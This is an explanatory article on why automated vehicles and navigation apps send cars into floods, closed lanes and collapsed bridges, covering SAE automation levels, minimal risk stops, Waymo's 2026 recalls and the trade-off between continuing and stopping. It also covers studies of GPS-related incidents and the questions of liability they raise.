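# Autonomous vehicle navigation failures and when automated systems should refuse to act

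## What does it mean for an automated vehicle to refuse to act?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Sometimes the vehicle should not carry on, for example when a road is flooded or a sensor has failed. Some failures happen because the vehicle, or a person following its directions, goes on anyway. Others happen because the vehicle stops or waits where stopping does harm. "Refusal" here means any decision not to go on as planned. It describes the vehicle's behaviour and does not imply that the vehicle has a will.

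On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo said the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and nobody was hurt.

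Four months earlier, a power cut had darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first, and that day the requests piled up. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the late answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that videos showed cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

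### Who makes the final choice

How much a refusal by the software matters depends on who makes the final decision. A navigation app only advises, so the driver steers and can ignore an instruction to take a track that looks washed out. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout and can override what the car is already doing. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task and needs nobody to watch it, so if it heads for a flood, no one in the car is responsible for stopping it.

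SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary and defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, the person does everything. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the driver supervises while software controls either steering or speed (Level 1) or both (Level 2). An automated driving system (ADS) begins at Level 3, where the system drives under set conditions but a person must stand ready to respond to a takeover request, which J3016 calls a "request to intervene." A Level 4 system must also handle its own failures and the limits of its set conditions without relying on anyone to step in. A Level 5 system has no set conditions and can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

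The automation level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so the same person can be a passenger on the motorway and a driver on the slip road a minute later. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can establish it conclusively. A navigation app has no level because SAE International excludes systems that only inform or warn, and treats route choice as a strategic matter outside the driving task. In a robotaxi, however, the fleet's software may choose the route as well as drive, with no human driver in between.

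### From map to motion

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design of an automated driving system (ADS) as a chain of perception, prediction, planning and control. A stored map and a chosen route come before this chain, and a refusal can begin at any link in it.

The map records which roads exist and which the vehicle may use. Refusal at this level means that someone has marked a road as closed or removed it from the permitted area. The route planner then picks a sequence of roads, and it can refuse by routing around a road or by returning no route.

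Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. It refuses by reporting a low confidence score or labeling an object "unknown" instead of guessing. Prediction estimates where other road users will move next. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, an output that reflects the uncertainty might be several incompatible forecasts, none clearly more likely than the others.

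Planning computes the car's own path. The planner refuses to act by rejecting the paths that lead onward and selecting one on which the car slows, stops or waits for an answer. Control carries out the chosen path through the steering, accelerator and brakes, and may detect that the car cannot follow it. SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to the left. A Level 4 system should detect the drift, correct it and continue in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it can stop.

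An automated vehicle's perception and prediction systems can only pass their uncertainty to the planner. If the planner gives that uncertainty too little weight, a car can detect floodwater and still drive into it. Tandon and colleagues classified eleven reported incidents by the stage that seemed to be at fault. They attributed one to perception alone, and the other ten involved planning or control. They worked from news reports and public records, so they had to judge what probably went wrong, but their results suggest that better sensors would not have been enough.

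Some newer systems replace the separate links with a single end-to-end model that turns sensor data into driving. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) hold in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. But it may lack a separate signal of uncertainty between perception and planning that an engineer could inspect.

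### Limits, fallback and the stopped car

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the maker designed the system to operate. It can cover the type of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the presence of clear lane markings. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor and enforce these limits themselves and to stay switched off outside them.

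The edge of an ODD is less clear than the definition suggests. One of J3016's examples is a highway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system can rely on its map or follow the car ahead, and it issues a takeover request only if they stay hidden for longer. The system therefore has to determine when a brief lapse means it has left its ODD. SAE International expects even a Level 5 car, which is not limited to an ODD, to pull over and wait when it meets a white-out, glare ice or a flooded road, since a human driver could not manage those either.

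Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. At Level 3, the person responds by driving on or stopping the car. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop on a road shoulder, at a depot, or in its current path. Some vehicles also have a separate function that brakes them to a stop wherever they are if a catastrophic failure disables the ADS. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from fallback.

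J3016 does not define the minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that brings the car to its minimal risk condition. Brettin and colleagues take a definition from European Union rules, under which the manoeuvre is meant to minimise risk to the occupants and other traffic by stopping the car in a "safe condition". They avoid the word "safe" themselves because the least risky stop available can still be riskier than people would accept.

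In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asked how bad a stop can be and still count as a minimal risk condition. Stopping places range from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. Smith argues that if the minimal risk condition is simply whatever a given automated driving system can manage, then every system that can stop will achieve it, and the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears.

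Smith's remedy is to distinguish the stop a system can achieve from the stop we should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the best achievable and all we should expect. Suppose instead that a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the ADS has still failed, because the car itself could have reached the shoulder. Smith concedes that this approach requires someone to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, and that it is not obvious on which side a brake actuator falls. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* applied the same reasoning to cars that wait for remote help. Arguably, a system that just pauses in an active lane, in a way that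 a human driver would not, belongs at Level 3.

The terms are also changing. A May 2026 proposal to amend draft United Nations rules, listed by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal", but the range of stopping places is as wide as before. The possible end states in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* include a stop in lane, a stop on the shoulder, an exit from the highway and the nearest parking spot.

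### The range of refusals

A parked car can refuse a trip by staying parked, but a moving car has to keep driving while it slows down. A car travelling at 40 mph, about 18 metres per second, and braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs roughly six seconds and 53 metres to stop. During that time it may be relying on the same sensors that gave it reason to stop, and the traffic behind has to react.

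| Refusal | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a route | The operator or the software excludes a road, or finds a way round it | The detour has hazards of its own, or the information is out of date |
| Decline to start | The ADS stays off outside its ODD | The traveller has no transport, or drives in the same bad conditions |
| Slow down | The car goes on, with more time to sense and react | Faster traffic closes in from behind, and the hazard is still ahead |
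| Stop in lane | The car brakes in its current path | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks the road |
| Pull over | The car leaves the traffic for a shoulder or kerb | It has to cross lanes, perhaps with damaged sensors |
| Ask a person | Remote staff give information or suggest a path, and the ADS keeps driving | The car waits, and the answer may come late or be wrong |
| Hand over control | A takeover request tells the person in the car to drive | The person is not ready |
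| Withdraw the fleet | The operator pauses the service and parks its cars | Many cars need somewhere to stop at once |

These often work together. SAE International describes a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Operators can also refuse on behalf of every vehicle they run. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. During the blackout, it suspended service and directed its cars to pull over.

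J3016 allows for a strategy that weighs the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. The best choice depends heavily on the road. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons a car might begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to a passenger's misbehaviour, and then ask what an operator should do with the stopped car. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because the surrounding traffic is moving so much faster. The difference in speed is smaller on an urban street. Moving the car again is also risky, since a damaged vehicle may swerve or the remote connection may drop halfway. Their ranking of these risks is illustrative and not based on crash data. In an earlier simulation, several of Brettin's group examined a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another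 vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, that response could count as unsafe.

Kröger and Brettin conclude that in some cases staying put and moving on may both be unacceptable. They suggest narrowing the operational design domain so that a car drives only where it could also stop at acceptable risk. The car would then refuse at the start of the trip or when choosing a route, without having to brake in traffic, but it would serve fewer roads.

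### Two kinds of error

Wrongful action means continuing when the vehicle should have refused. Wrongful refusal means stopping, waiting or declining when continuing would have been better. A designer can reduce either error by accepting more of the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet meets 1,000 stretches of standing water, 20 of them too deep to cross, and that each car estimates the chance that the water ahead is impassable. If the cars stop only when that estimate exceeds 50 percent, they might stop at 14 of the deep stretches and 10 of the shallow ones, which makes 6 wrongful actions and 10 wrongful refusals. If they stop whenever it exceeds 5 percent, they might stop at 19 of the deep stretches and 150 of the shallow ones. The lower threshold keeps five more cars out of deep water but adds 140 needless stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the cars stop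 and who is behind them. Better sensing could reduce both kinds of error, but the designer would still have to choose a threshold.

A car that slows down or asks for help still has to either act or refuse. If it slows down and then enters the flood, it has still committed a wrongful action, and if it asks for help, it is refusing to act until it gets an answer. Experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) noted that staying behind another vehicle may carry little risk at first, but prolonged hesitation can make the situation more dangerous as the traffic changes. A wait that was right when it began can therefore become a wrongful refusal.

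## Why do navigation apps send drivers onto impassable roads?

A navigation app acts wrongly when it recommends a route across a collapsed bridge, even though it only gives advice. Such errors often come from how route-planning software handles unrecorded facts.

### How the software picks a route

The app stores the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links. Each link has attributes such as length, speed limit, surface and permitted direction. The software uses these to calculate a weight for each link, usually the number of minutes a car needs to drive it. If enough people use a road, the software can replace the assumed speed with speeds measured from their phones.

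The software then searches for the chain of links with the shortest total travel time. The classic method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, starts at the origin and records the time to each neighbouring junction. It moves to the unvisited junction it can reach soonest, examines the links leading on from there, and updates its times wherever it finds a quicker way. It repeats this until the junction it moves to is the destination. Commercial apps use faster methods that work out parts of the answer in advance, but the principle is the same. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a smart-cities research centre at Berkeley, explains in Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here* that the next route "is a function of the network you have given it".

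That network has many gaps. Someone may have traced a track from an aerial photograph without recording whether it is gravel or sand, how wide it is, or whether snow closes it in winter. The search needs a value for every link, so the software typically fills gaps with defaults, such as the usual speed for that class of road, no height limit, and open all year. These defaults suit most roads, but they make a track with almost no recorded details look like an ordinary open road.

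Live traffic data help least on remote tracks, because few phones travel along them. An empty road is also hard to interpret, since it may be fast or drivers may be avoiding it for good reason. Communications of the ACM reports that during the 2017 wildfires in the Los Angeles area, some apps detected empty roads and routed drivers into danger zones.

A default speed can change which route the software picks, as an example with invented numbers shows. A driver can choose between a 60 km paved road, which takes 45 minutes at 80 km/h, and a 30 km track with no surface data. The software applies a default speed of 60 km/h to the track, calculates a time of 30 minutes and picks the track. With any default below 40 km/h, it would have picked the paved road.

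Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the track is impassable, and that a driver who gets stuck loses 480 minutes in all, instead of spending 30 on the track. The expected time by the track is then

30(1 − *p*) + 480*p* = 30 + 450*p* minutes.

This exceeds 45 minutes once *p* is greater than 15/450, or about 3.3 percent. Eight hours is a mild stranding, however. If the driver loses four days, the threshold falls to about 0.26 percent, or one track in 380. Software that minimises only driving time treats the chance of getting stuck as zero.

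### What the news reports show

*Understanding "Death by GPS"*, published by Lin, Kuehl and colleagues in 2017, was the first systematic study of catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices. The researchers asked several police departments and two US safety agencies for records and found that no database existed. They used news reports instead, as public health researchers sometimes do to study rare events. They searched the LexisNexis archive for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion columns and duplicate accounts, 158 separate incidents remained.

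Two coders, each with degrees in both geography and computing, recorded what happened in each article, how serious it was, the weather, the road surface and the apparent technical cause. Both coded the same 40 articles to check their consistency. Their agreement on technical cause gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The articles had enough detail to assign a cause in 120 of the 158 incidents.

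| Technical cause | Incidents | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong attributes: surface, width and other physical features | 30 | 25% |
| Missing or wrong attributes: clearance height | 17 | 14% |
| Missing or wrong attributes: all others, such as traffic rules, blockages and ferry lines mapped as roads | 17 | 14% |
| Poor spoken or visual instructions | 18 | 15% |
| Wrong or unexplained route preference | 18 | 15% |
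| Wrong choice between similar place names | 8 | 7% |
| Place name linked to the wrong location | 7 | 6% |
| Missing or wrong map objects, such as roads | 5 | 4% |

Missing or wrong road attributes played a part in 64 incidents, or 53 percent. The study's best-known figure, that missing road characteristics contributed to over 24 percent of incidents, refers only to the 30 that involved physical features. Very few incidents happened because a road was missing from the map. Lin and colleagues suggest that data providers were adding roads faster than they were adding the information needed to route vehicles along them safely.

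The 158 incidents killed 52 people, including two children, but some of those deaths were in crashes where the route was sound. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and better road data would have done little to protect a cyclist killed by a driver who was zooming in on a map. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and in 31 a vehicle was stranded or stuck. Strandings were more common on dirt roads and in severe weather than chance would predict.

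Because the study relies on news reports, it cannot establish how often these incidents happen or whether drivers are safer with an app or a paper map. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many trips ended well. Journalists tend to favour fatal accidents, which may inflate the share of deaths, but a driver who dies alone may leave no evidence that a device was involved. About 97 percent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, and the coders had to infer causes from journalists' accounts. The 53 percent figure is good evidence that missing attributes are a recurring problem, but a poor estimate of their share in all such accidents.

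A later study, which Johannes Schöning also worked on, found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in the same archive. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, half of the reported traffic disruptions were jams and a third came from heavy vehicles passing through. This team studied harm to traffic and neighbourhoods, so its lower total is not a replication of the earlier count or evidence that strandings have become rarer.

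### From Death Valley to Hickory

In August 2009, Alicia Sanchez was following a GPS device through Death Valley, California, with her six-year-old son when their car got stuck on a remote track. A park ranger found them days later, after the boy had died. In summer heat like Death Valley's, losing as many hours as in the worked example can be fatal.

The failure at a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, was different because people had reported the collapse that was missing from the map. Part of the bridge fell in 2013 and nobody repaired it. On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home and, according to his family, following Google Maps. His Jeep went off the broken edge, and he drowned in the creek about 20 feet below.

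In September 2023, his widow, Alicia Paxson, sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and the parties she considers responsible for the bridge. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the court filing included messages a Hickory resident had sent through the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family says Google took no further action. It also argues that Google could have noticed from its own traffic data that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013.

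WCNC Charlotte (2023) compared screenshots from two apps. MapQuest showed a break in the road, while Google Maps showed one continuous road. In a route planner's graph, the two maps would differ by a single link. Google expressed sympathy to the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. No verdict or settlement in the claim against Google has been widely reported.

In November 2024, three men died near Bareilly in northern India when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river. Police said that floods had washed away part of the bridge earlier that year and that the navigation system did not show the change. They opened a case against public works engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official, so the investigation covered both the missing barriers and the map.

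Similar accidents continue. In September 2026 a motorcyclist relying on Google Maps in West Bengal fell into a coal mine and lay there injured all night, according to Jagran's *गूगल मैप पर रास्ता देखना पड़ा भारी* (2026). *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) recalls that in November 2023 the app offered motorists returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but in the summer of 2026 an Arizona sheriff was again warning drivers about the app.

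### Why drivers comply

Drivers failed to stop partly because many of them did not know the area. Lin and colleagues found that 78 percent of the incidents they could classify involved non-local drivers, but they could not classify 37 percent of cases. People also probably use navigation more when away from home, which may account for some of the high share. One woman who drove into a swamp said she did not know the area and had assumed the road was all right.

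A rough road is only weak evidence to a visitor that the route is wrong, because real shortcuts can be rough too. A British family whose car was stuck for four days on a muddy unsealed road in Australia had thought their navigation device was offering them a significant shortcut. By the time such a road becomes clearly bad, turning round may be difficult, and the driver may believe they have already driven most of it.

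Past success also misleads drivers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driver has followed 500 odd-looking instructions without trouble. A common statistical rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trouble-free trials, which means the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That is well below the 3.3 percent threshold for an eight-hour stranding, but more than twice the threshold for a four-day one. Everyday use can therefore justify trusting an app about ordinary delays, but it gives very little evidence about rare disasters.

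Navigation apps sometimes show a car on a road when it is not on one. Positioning signals are imprecise, so apps use map matching, which moves the displayed position onto the nearest mapped road. Lin and colleagues suspect that this contributed to three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks beside a road. The screen would have placed them on the road, and in the dark they could see little to show that it was wrong. In one case, a driver got an instruction from his device to turn right where a motorway ramp ran immediately beside a railway. He turned onto the tracks, drove ten kilometres along them, and jumped out before a train destroyed the car.

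Earlier research reviewed by Lin and colleagues found that drivers using navigation devices became disengaged from their surroundings, and that the devices may impair people's memory of the places they pass. A driver who eventually doubts the route may then have a poorer idea of how to get back.

### Is the driver alone to blame?

The case for blaming the driver is strongest when the danger is in plain view. Near Herisau in Switzerland, cars and delivery vehicles keep getting stuck on a steep gravel trail that is closed to vehicles, and SNSF describes drivers following their devices instead of paying attention to signs. A driver can see a sign or open water, but the software often lacks information about either. If drivers could pass all responsibility to the app, they would have less reason to watch the road.

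The Hickory case does not fit that account. It was dark and raining, and the family says the road was unlit. The State Highway Patrol said barricades normally blocked the bridge but had been removed after vandals damaged them, Mahoning Matters reported. The road was private, and the county and the state transport department told WCNC Charlotte that they therefore had no authority to repair it. The original developer's company had dissolved. If the family's account is right, Google had received specific warnings two years earlier, while Paxson had none. Whoever controlled the land could have maintained a barrier, and Google could have removed the link from its map.

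Moral responsibility may be shared in this way, but US courts have given claimants little to rely on. In an earlier case, a car hit Lauren Rosenberg while she was following walking directions from Google Maps. According to the legal-information site Enjuris, the court found that Google owed her no duty of care. In its blog post *Google Maps Shows the Path to Avoiding Liability for User Injuries* (2011), the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd expected the case to help shield digital publishers from liability when users hurt themselves.

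The Paxson suit differs in claiming that Google knew about this particular hazard. A McGraw Hill teaching note on the case, *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), treats that knowledge as the key evidence. It accepts that Google had no obligation to repair the bridge, but says the company arguably had one to redirect or warn drivers. The driver's own conduct still matters a great deal, because under North Carolina's contributory negligence rule, a claimant whose carelessness contributed to the accident generally recovers nothing. The family also alleges gross negligence, against which that defence generally fails.

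Claimants can also sue under product liability law, which can hold the maker of a defective product liable without proof that it was careless. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2025) found that no US appeals court had directly decided whether consumer software counts as a product, and that trial courts had reached opposite conclusions about the same app. Courts usually exclude ideas and expression from product liability, so a navigation company could argue that a map is published information. But some courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and turn-by-turn directions seem closer to a chart than to a guidebook.

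### What would keep drivers off these roads

A penalty for unknown roads may be the simplest change, because it alters the travel-time estimates and leaves the route search as it is. In the worked example, the software could assume 35 km/h on a track with no surface data, which makes the track a 51-minute drive. It could instead assume a 5 percent chance of getting stuck, which raises the expected time to 52.5 minutes. Either way, it would pick the paved road. The city of Berkeley has changed the apps' estimates without changing their software, by placing giant flowerpots in intersections. Macfarlane explains that traffic slows down, the apps receive the slower speeds, and the streets become less attractive as shortcuts.

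A penalty also keeps a farmhouse reachable when its only access is an unsurveyed track, because every route there carries the same penalty. Lin and colleagues go further and suggest that data providers might leave a road out of the network until they have good data on at least its surface and clearance height. That would protect visitors but disadvantage people who live on poorly mapped roads. They also want software to account for the vehicle, since an SUV can manage tracks that would trap a saloon car. It is hard to estimate the chance that a given track is impassable, and a penalty based on a bad estimate could send people on long detours for no benefit.

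Weather data would help with some of that. Lin and colleagues suggest that software should not send ordinary cars down dirt roads after 20 centimetres of rain in a day, and they believe simple rules like this would have prevented a substantial number of the strandings. Closure feeds would help in fewer cases, because temporary blockages accounted for only three of the 120 incidents with a known cause. A feed from public road agencies also might never have included a private bridge like the one at Hickory.

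Closure data can also be wrong. In September 2026 Google Maps showed Scotland's A9, a major trunk road, as closed when it was open, and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three Perthshire villages could no longer get out of their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems. The app wrongly refused to use an open road, and the detour caused the harm. A closure that diverts thousands of cars ought to need stronger confirmation than one on a track used by a few people a week.

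User reports can fill gaps in official sources if someone acts on them. At Hickory the reports apparently reached Google, but the road stayed on the map. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) explains that the app asks other users to confirm short-term hazards and normally removes a report if nobody does. In October 2026 a fault was keeping some of these reports live for hours or even days. Automatic expiry makes sense for a crash on a busy road, but on a remote track a lack of confirmation may only mean that nobody has driven there. A report of a fallen bridge should therefore stay active until someone has checked the bridge.

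Warnings have to be specific to be of much use. Lin and colleagues note that a general instruction to watch the road is ineffective, and argue that software should warn drivers when a route may lead through unsafe territory. They cite a Canadian couple who chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada, which included a little-maintained road. The couple were stranded there for 49 days and the husband died. A useful warning might have been that the map had no surface data for the next 30 km. The Swiss team also favours giving drivers more information and letting them choose. But visitors may not know how to interpret it, and reading it while driving is another distraction, so apps should show it before departure.

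An app should decline to give a route when the only way to the destination crosses a road known to be impassable. Refusal is harder to justify when the app lacks data on whether the road is passable, because the driver may set off without guidance or switch to a less cautious app, and someone escaping a wildfire may have no other road. As a compromise, the app could show the route but withhold turn-by-turn guidance until the driver accepts the unknown stretch.

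It is uncertain how well these measures would work, because Lin and colleagues drew their proposals from the incidents and did not test them on drivers. Macfarlane knew of no change to the routing software that addressed the related problem of apps diverting heavy traffic onto small local roads. Lin and colleagues expected road attributes, access rules and weather data to matter even more for automated cars.

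## Why have driverless cars entered floods and closed roads?

A driverless car has no driver to overrule a bad route, so its software has to catch the mistake. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's software failed to do that at floods, closed freeway lanes and stopped school buses. Each failure led to a recall, which in US law is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out a recall by sending them new software or keeping them off certain roads.

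The recall filings are the most useful record of these cases because Waymo wrote them with access to its cars' data. But they are brief and give only the company's account. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on the flood, the spring freeway incidents and the school buses. The explanations below are based on the few sentences in which the company described what its cars did.

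### Floodwater

The failure in San Antonio was in planning, because the car detected the water early enough to slow down. In the filing published by NHTSA, Waymo describes the defect, saying a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

Waymo said the defect affected "higher speed roadways" and did not explain why. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, so a planner may require stronger evidence of a flood before stopping there. In an example with invented numbers, a planner assigns a penalty of 100 to entering impassable water, 3 to stopping on a 25 mph street and 10 to stopping on a 40 mph road. If it estimates an 8 percent chance that the water is impassable, the expected penalty for continuing is 8. The car would therefore stop on the street but continue on the faster road, even with the same sensor readings. Waymo has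 not said that its planner works this way, and a simpler programming fault could produce the same behaviour.

The company restricted the fleet on the day of the flood, and four days later its internal Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to the filing, the cars had received an interim limit on when and where they could drive, although Electrek (2026) described the fix as an over-the-air software update. The limit did not change how a car would respond if it still encountered deep water.

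Waymo told Transport Topics, a trade publication, that it was working on "additional software safeguards". On 11 May the regulator, NHTSA, told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company had not supplied a final remedy and must submit an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

The interim limits depended on knowing where flooding was likely. On 20 May, a month after they took effect, a Waymo car entered floodwater in Atlanta, where the flooding had begun before the official weather alert. For example, if a street floods at 5.00 and the alert comes at 5.20, a limit triggered by the alert would not keep cars away for the first 20 minutes.

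A late alert can explain why a car was still on a flooded street, but not why the car failed to stop when the water was in front of it. Earlier alerts would reduce the number of such encounters, but the car would still need a reliable way to handle the rest.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Within a year it had suspended or restricted freeway driving three times. The spring dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, and the autumn dates come mainly from press accounts of the later recall.

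| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviewed these events and restricted freeway driving while it made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decided on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
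| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software, and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo released an update meant to reduce encounters with closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
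| 17 November | California announced the restriction, and Waymo confirmed a pause in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. But the construction was planned, so if information about it had reached the map or route planner beforehand, the cars could have avoided the ramps without recognising a sign. Waymo's first response included better awareness of freeway closures, which suggests that it also saw the missing information as a problem.

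The Bay Area cars encountered cones, which are harder to interpret than a wall. The US federal manual on traffic signs and markings allows cones along a closed lane to stand about 130 feet, or 40 metres, apart on a 65 mph road. A car about five metres long fits easily through the gap. A planner that detects only physical obstacles would classify the lane as open, so the software has to treat a row of cones as one boundary.

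Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding "other freeway hazards", or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a fault in perception, while recognising it and entering anyway to avoid something else would be a fault in planning. The company did not identify the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

Merging traffic may be one cause. Passenger Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Where lanes merge, other vehicles move into a car's path, and the software may treat an empty lane behind cones as the way to avoid them. This fits Waymo's explanation about other hazards, but a passenger cannot see how the software ranked its options.

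The June update addressed both explanations. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a zone, which would reduce the harm if the first two changes failed. Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone, and improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Wilkins (2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a San Francisco construction zone in May while police chased it, in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

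The update did not end the incursions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents from the start of October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The November recall concerns all closed lanes, not just the construction zones named in June, since a crash or a police operation can also close a lane. But the last three cars drove into lanes that cones had closed for construction, the situation the June update was meant to handle.

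The recall also covers two generations of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved both the fifth and the sixth, so the problem is unlikely to come from a single set of sensors.

In one of the November incidents, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to hold back all the traffic behind them. Rivers describes a Waymo car that briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before police blocked it. No map could have shown this closure, because the officers created it as they drove. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, or it may have recognised them as police but not stayed behind them for that reason.

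#### When did the November incursions happen?

Reports give different dates for when three cars entered the construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it happened on 5 November, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Rivers reports that, according to the recall filing, three vehicles entered closed lanes on 9 November.

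These could be two separate events, or the same event with one wrong date. If they were separate, the three cars on 5 November could be among the eight incidents that Waymo counted up to 6 November, with another three cars following on the 9th. If there was only one event, the later date seems more likely. Rivers writes that the construction incident happened the day before the attempt to overtake the police, so a 9 November date would plausibly put the police incident on the 10th, the day before California acted. The published accounts do not settle the question.

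The difference matters because entries into a closure on 5 November would not show whether the 6 November update worked. However, Waymo's own filing lists three entries after the update, so the update was not enough on either reading.

California's restriction took effect on 11 November, but here too the public learned of it later, when the DMV announced it on the 17th. It applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. Waymo replied that the US 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and said it would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

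*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), so the pause did not affect the other eight. California's restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, and Paoletto adds that the company must first show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

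#### How dangerous were they?

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 24 closed-lane incidents it counted for 2026. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* covers the 13 spring cases, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers the autumn ones.

Twenty-four entries is a small sample for judging how often a rare event happens. The rule of thumb used earlier for navigation apps, three divided by the number of trouble-free trials, gives an upper limit of one collision in every eight entries. That limit assumes the entries were independent, but they were not. At least 15 of the 24 happened on just three days, when several cars made the same mistake, probably in similar conditions. The lack of collisions could mean that workers were far from the cars each time or that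 the cars avoided them well.

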